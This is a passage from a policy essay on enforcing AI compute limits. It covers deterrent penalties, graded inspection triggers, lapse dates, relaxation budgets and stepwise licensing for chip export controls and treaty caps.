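When one party violates an agreement, the others need to stop the violation and discourage the next one. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless that government fears consequences that outweigh its gains. According to Roberts, Iklé distinguished measures that restore the earlier military balance from measures that punish. If the injured side only restores the balance, a government loses nothing by trying to cheat.

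The necessary penalty depends on d, the chance that the other parties both detect a violation and act on it:

smallest deterrent penalty = gain × (1 − d) ÷ d

This assumes that a violator who gets caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty. If governments detect and act on 95 percent of violations, a penalty of about 5 percent of the gain is enough. If they detect 95 percent but act on only half of those, the penalty has to be 1.1 times the gain. Iklé doubted that governments would keep up their penalties, and he expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short".

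Penalties would be inappropriate when a government lawfully raises its own limit or a state grows to 80 percent of a treaty cap, because neither has broken a promise. The people entitled to decide need to see the total change and its likely effects, and then confirm, amend or reverse the new level. The warning would have served its purpose even if Congress reviewed the figures and chose to keep a looser limit.

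Nobody may know at first whether a change is lawful. A sensible response therefore begins with questions, which are appropriate either way.

### Graded triggers

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe options for an inspector with ambiguous evidence. The inspector can ask for clarification, investigate a suspicious site more closely, or use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, the inspector can demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Closer investigations also burden the inspected state, so it has a reason to keep good records.

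For a treaty cap on chip stocks, the responses could depend on how much of its cap a state has used. The last column assumes growth of 5 percent a month.

| Share of cap | Response | Months until the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | the state explains its growth and discloses its orders | 14 |
| 60 percent | inspectors audit the stock | 10 |
| 70 percent | new orders need the other parties' consent | 7 |
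| 90 percent | suppliers suspend deliveries | 2 |

Chips the state had already ordered would keep arriving after its stock reached 70 percent of its cap. Six more months of deliveries would bring the stock to 94 percent, so the last trigger has to stop the deliveries themselves. Since the state would still be below its cap, the treaty has to include these duties from the start.

For a rise in the permitted chip level, the triggers could be multiples of the January 2026 threshold of 21,000 TPP. BIS might have to explain any increase in writing, wait for an outside assessment before going above 42,000, and win a vote in Congress before going above 63,000.

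The main weakness is delay, because a state can answer every question slowly and incompletely while its stock of chips keeps growing. The treaty should therefore set a date when the next response begins unless the parties have accepted the state's answers.

Someone could also commit many small violations that each lead only to a letter. Baker and colleagues suggest applying penalties partially or with some probability. Schelling similarly thought that an occasional unpredictable reaction could discourage probing. Random penalties work in theory, but a government would struggle to defend a suspension imposed at random.

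### Lapse dates

A relaxation can have a fixed expiry date, so that its supporters must get it renewed to keep it. Opponents of the MTOPS increases, by contrast, would have needed a new law to stop one. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide had to be renewed each year, and they shrank to almost nothing.

A review without a lapse date is much weaker, because the parties can meet, disagree and leave everything as it was. The non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention are both reviewed every five years, according to Roberts. That interval would also be too long for computing. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after five years a developer could stay under a fixed cap and still do what originally took 243 times as much compute.

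If the January 2026 rule had an 18-month lapse date, the presumption of denial for the H200 would return in July 2027 unless BIS renewed the relaxation. Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had and might rush to buy more before the deadline. A lapse date therefore controls future shipments much better than existing stocks.

The same problem would arise with a state near its treaty cap. The parties might let it exceed the cap by 5 percent for a year while it replaced old chips. At the end of the year it would have to switch off or remove the surplus, and the other parties would have to force it to if it refused.

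Renewal can also become a formality. It is more likely to involve a real decision if the law requires a new report on shipments and end-use checks each time.

### A budget for relaxations

A cumulative budget limits how far officials may loosen a rule before a higher authority has to decide. Suppose Congress let BIS double the permitted chip level from a baseline of 21,000 TPP. Two increases of 30 percent would bring it to about 35,500. A third would bring it to about 46,100, more than twice the baseline, so Congress would have to vote on it.

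The MTOPS limit for civilian buyers shows how such a budget might have worked. A fourfold budget from the 1996 level of 7,000 would have let officials make the first three increases, up to exactly 28,000, without Congress. Congress would then have voted on the jump to 85,000. With a twofold budget, it would have voted two increases earlier, on the rise to 20,000.

The choice of baseline also matters here. With the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP as the baseline, the January 2026 rule alone would have exceeded a fourfold budget.

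Officials could stay within the budget and loosen something else, such as the number of licences or the enforcement of existing rules. The budget should therefore also cover the aggregate TPP that BIS licenses, and the law should specify how to convert the budget if the unit changes. Some officials may feel entitled to use all of the budget.

For a treaty cap, the budget could cover every special allowance a state receives. Three allowances of 5 percent, each calculated on the previous total, raise its cap by almost 16 percent. If the budget were 10 percent, the second request would need every member's approval, because two such allowances raise the cap by 10.25 percent.

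### Automatic return of earlier restrictions

A relaxation can also end automatically when a stated event occurs. BIS could approve chip sales to a Chinese buyer on the condition that the presumption of denial returns for that buyer if officials can't complete an end-use check within 60 days. Under a treaty, a state that failed to make a declaration required above 70 percent of its cap could lose the right to import chips until inspectors had verified its stock.

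The event that triggers a penalty must be easy to observe. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, even if this means attaching the penalty to something unimportant, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A missed inspection works well because everyone can see that it happened, whereas "military use" would lead to a long argument.

This design removes the hesitation that kept European governments from restoring sanctions on Iran for six years, but it also removes discretion when it would be useful, such as when a flood makes an inspector miss the 60-day deadline. If the rule allows exceptions for such cases, governments can argue about the exceptions instead.

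The state also has to believe that compliance will end the restriction. If it expects its rivals to find another reason to withhold chips, it has little incentive to let the inspectors in.

Returning to the earlier rule is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so it does little to deter deliberate cheating unless the parties add a penalty. It suits lawful loosening better, because no one needs to be punished when a permitted experiment turns out badly.

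### Measuring one step before taking the next

Small steps have an advantage when each one provides information. Schelling imagines two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much. Neither wants to pay first. If they divide the sum into many small payments, each risks only one payment at a time and can stop if the other does.

BIS could divide a licence for 75,000 chips into five batches of 15,000 and release each batch only after checking the previous one. This would give the buyer a reason to cooperate until the last delivery, but BIS would lose that leverage afterwards, and the buyer would wait longer for a complete cluster.

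The same principle could apply to increases in the permitted chip level. Before a second increase, BIS would have to publish how many chips were exported under the first and whether they were where the buyers said. It would need to keep the reporting threshold at the old level, because each MTOPS increase eliminated records about the computers it released from control.

The waiting period should start when the chips arrive. BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, but no chips had arrived by May, so an assessment then would have found no harm. Even after delivery, a new cluster may take months to produce a model, and its military uses may remain secret, so BIS would often have to decide with only part of the evidence.

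If a state is near its treaty cap, the parties could grant it an extra 2 percent, count its chips, and then consider its next request. They can count chips quickly enough to do this, but it is much harder to find out whether the extra computing power has made anyone less safe.

### Flexibility against ratchets

Limits have to change as technology improves. Unchanged, the 1996 computer limit would soon have covered ordinary office machines. All five designs allow increases but slow them down, and Congress can be very slow. The Remote Access Security Act still wasn't law ten months after the House passed it. A lapse date could end a sensible relaxation only because Congress ran out of time.

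If a rule is harder to loosen than to tighten, mistakes that make it too strict also become harder to correct. If every relaxation had needed approval from Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule would have stayed in force until Congress voted to repeal it, however badly it worked.

One reply is to give new restrictions lapse dates as well. This seems fair for export controls meant to preserve a lead, since an overly strict control loses sales and annoys allies. Lapse dates would be a poor design for a safety cap, because if the parties deadlocked over renewing it, the training runs they most feared could become legal. Making such a cap easier to tighten than to loosen is defensible if the danger is as great as the cap's supporters think. If they are wrong, though, the same rule will make their mistake hard to correct.

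False alarms also do harm. Roberts recalls that in the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its proxies of chemical and biological attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The accusations failed to convince many allies, who concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in imposing penalties.

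Graded triggers reduce the harm from false alarms, because a mistaken question does far less damage than a mistaken suspension. It also helps if a standing body asks the questions routinely. The United States and the Soviet Union created such a body in 1972 to discuss compliance with their nuclear agreements, among other things. But a real violator will also say that the alarm is false, and a slower procedure gives the violator more time.

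States may also refuse to join a treaty with intrusive checks. The later stages that Baker and colleagues propose could let foreign inspectors read a developer's code. The parties can reserve such checks for cases that milder ones haven't resolved, and they can restrict trade with non-members to press them to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans sales of certain chemicals to non-members, and a compute treaty could do the same with chips. This would put strong pressure on a country that imports all its chips, but much less on the United States, or on China if it could make enough of its own.

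The checks may also have to cover more sites over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive if dangerous capabilities need less compute, because more people could then violate the agreement. A government that agreed to inspections at ten large data centres might later have to accept them at a thousand small ones. Fewer governments may sign a treaty that requires this expansion from the start, but if the treaty leaves it for later, governments that signed can refuse it.
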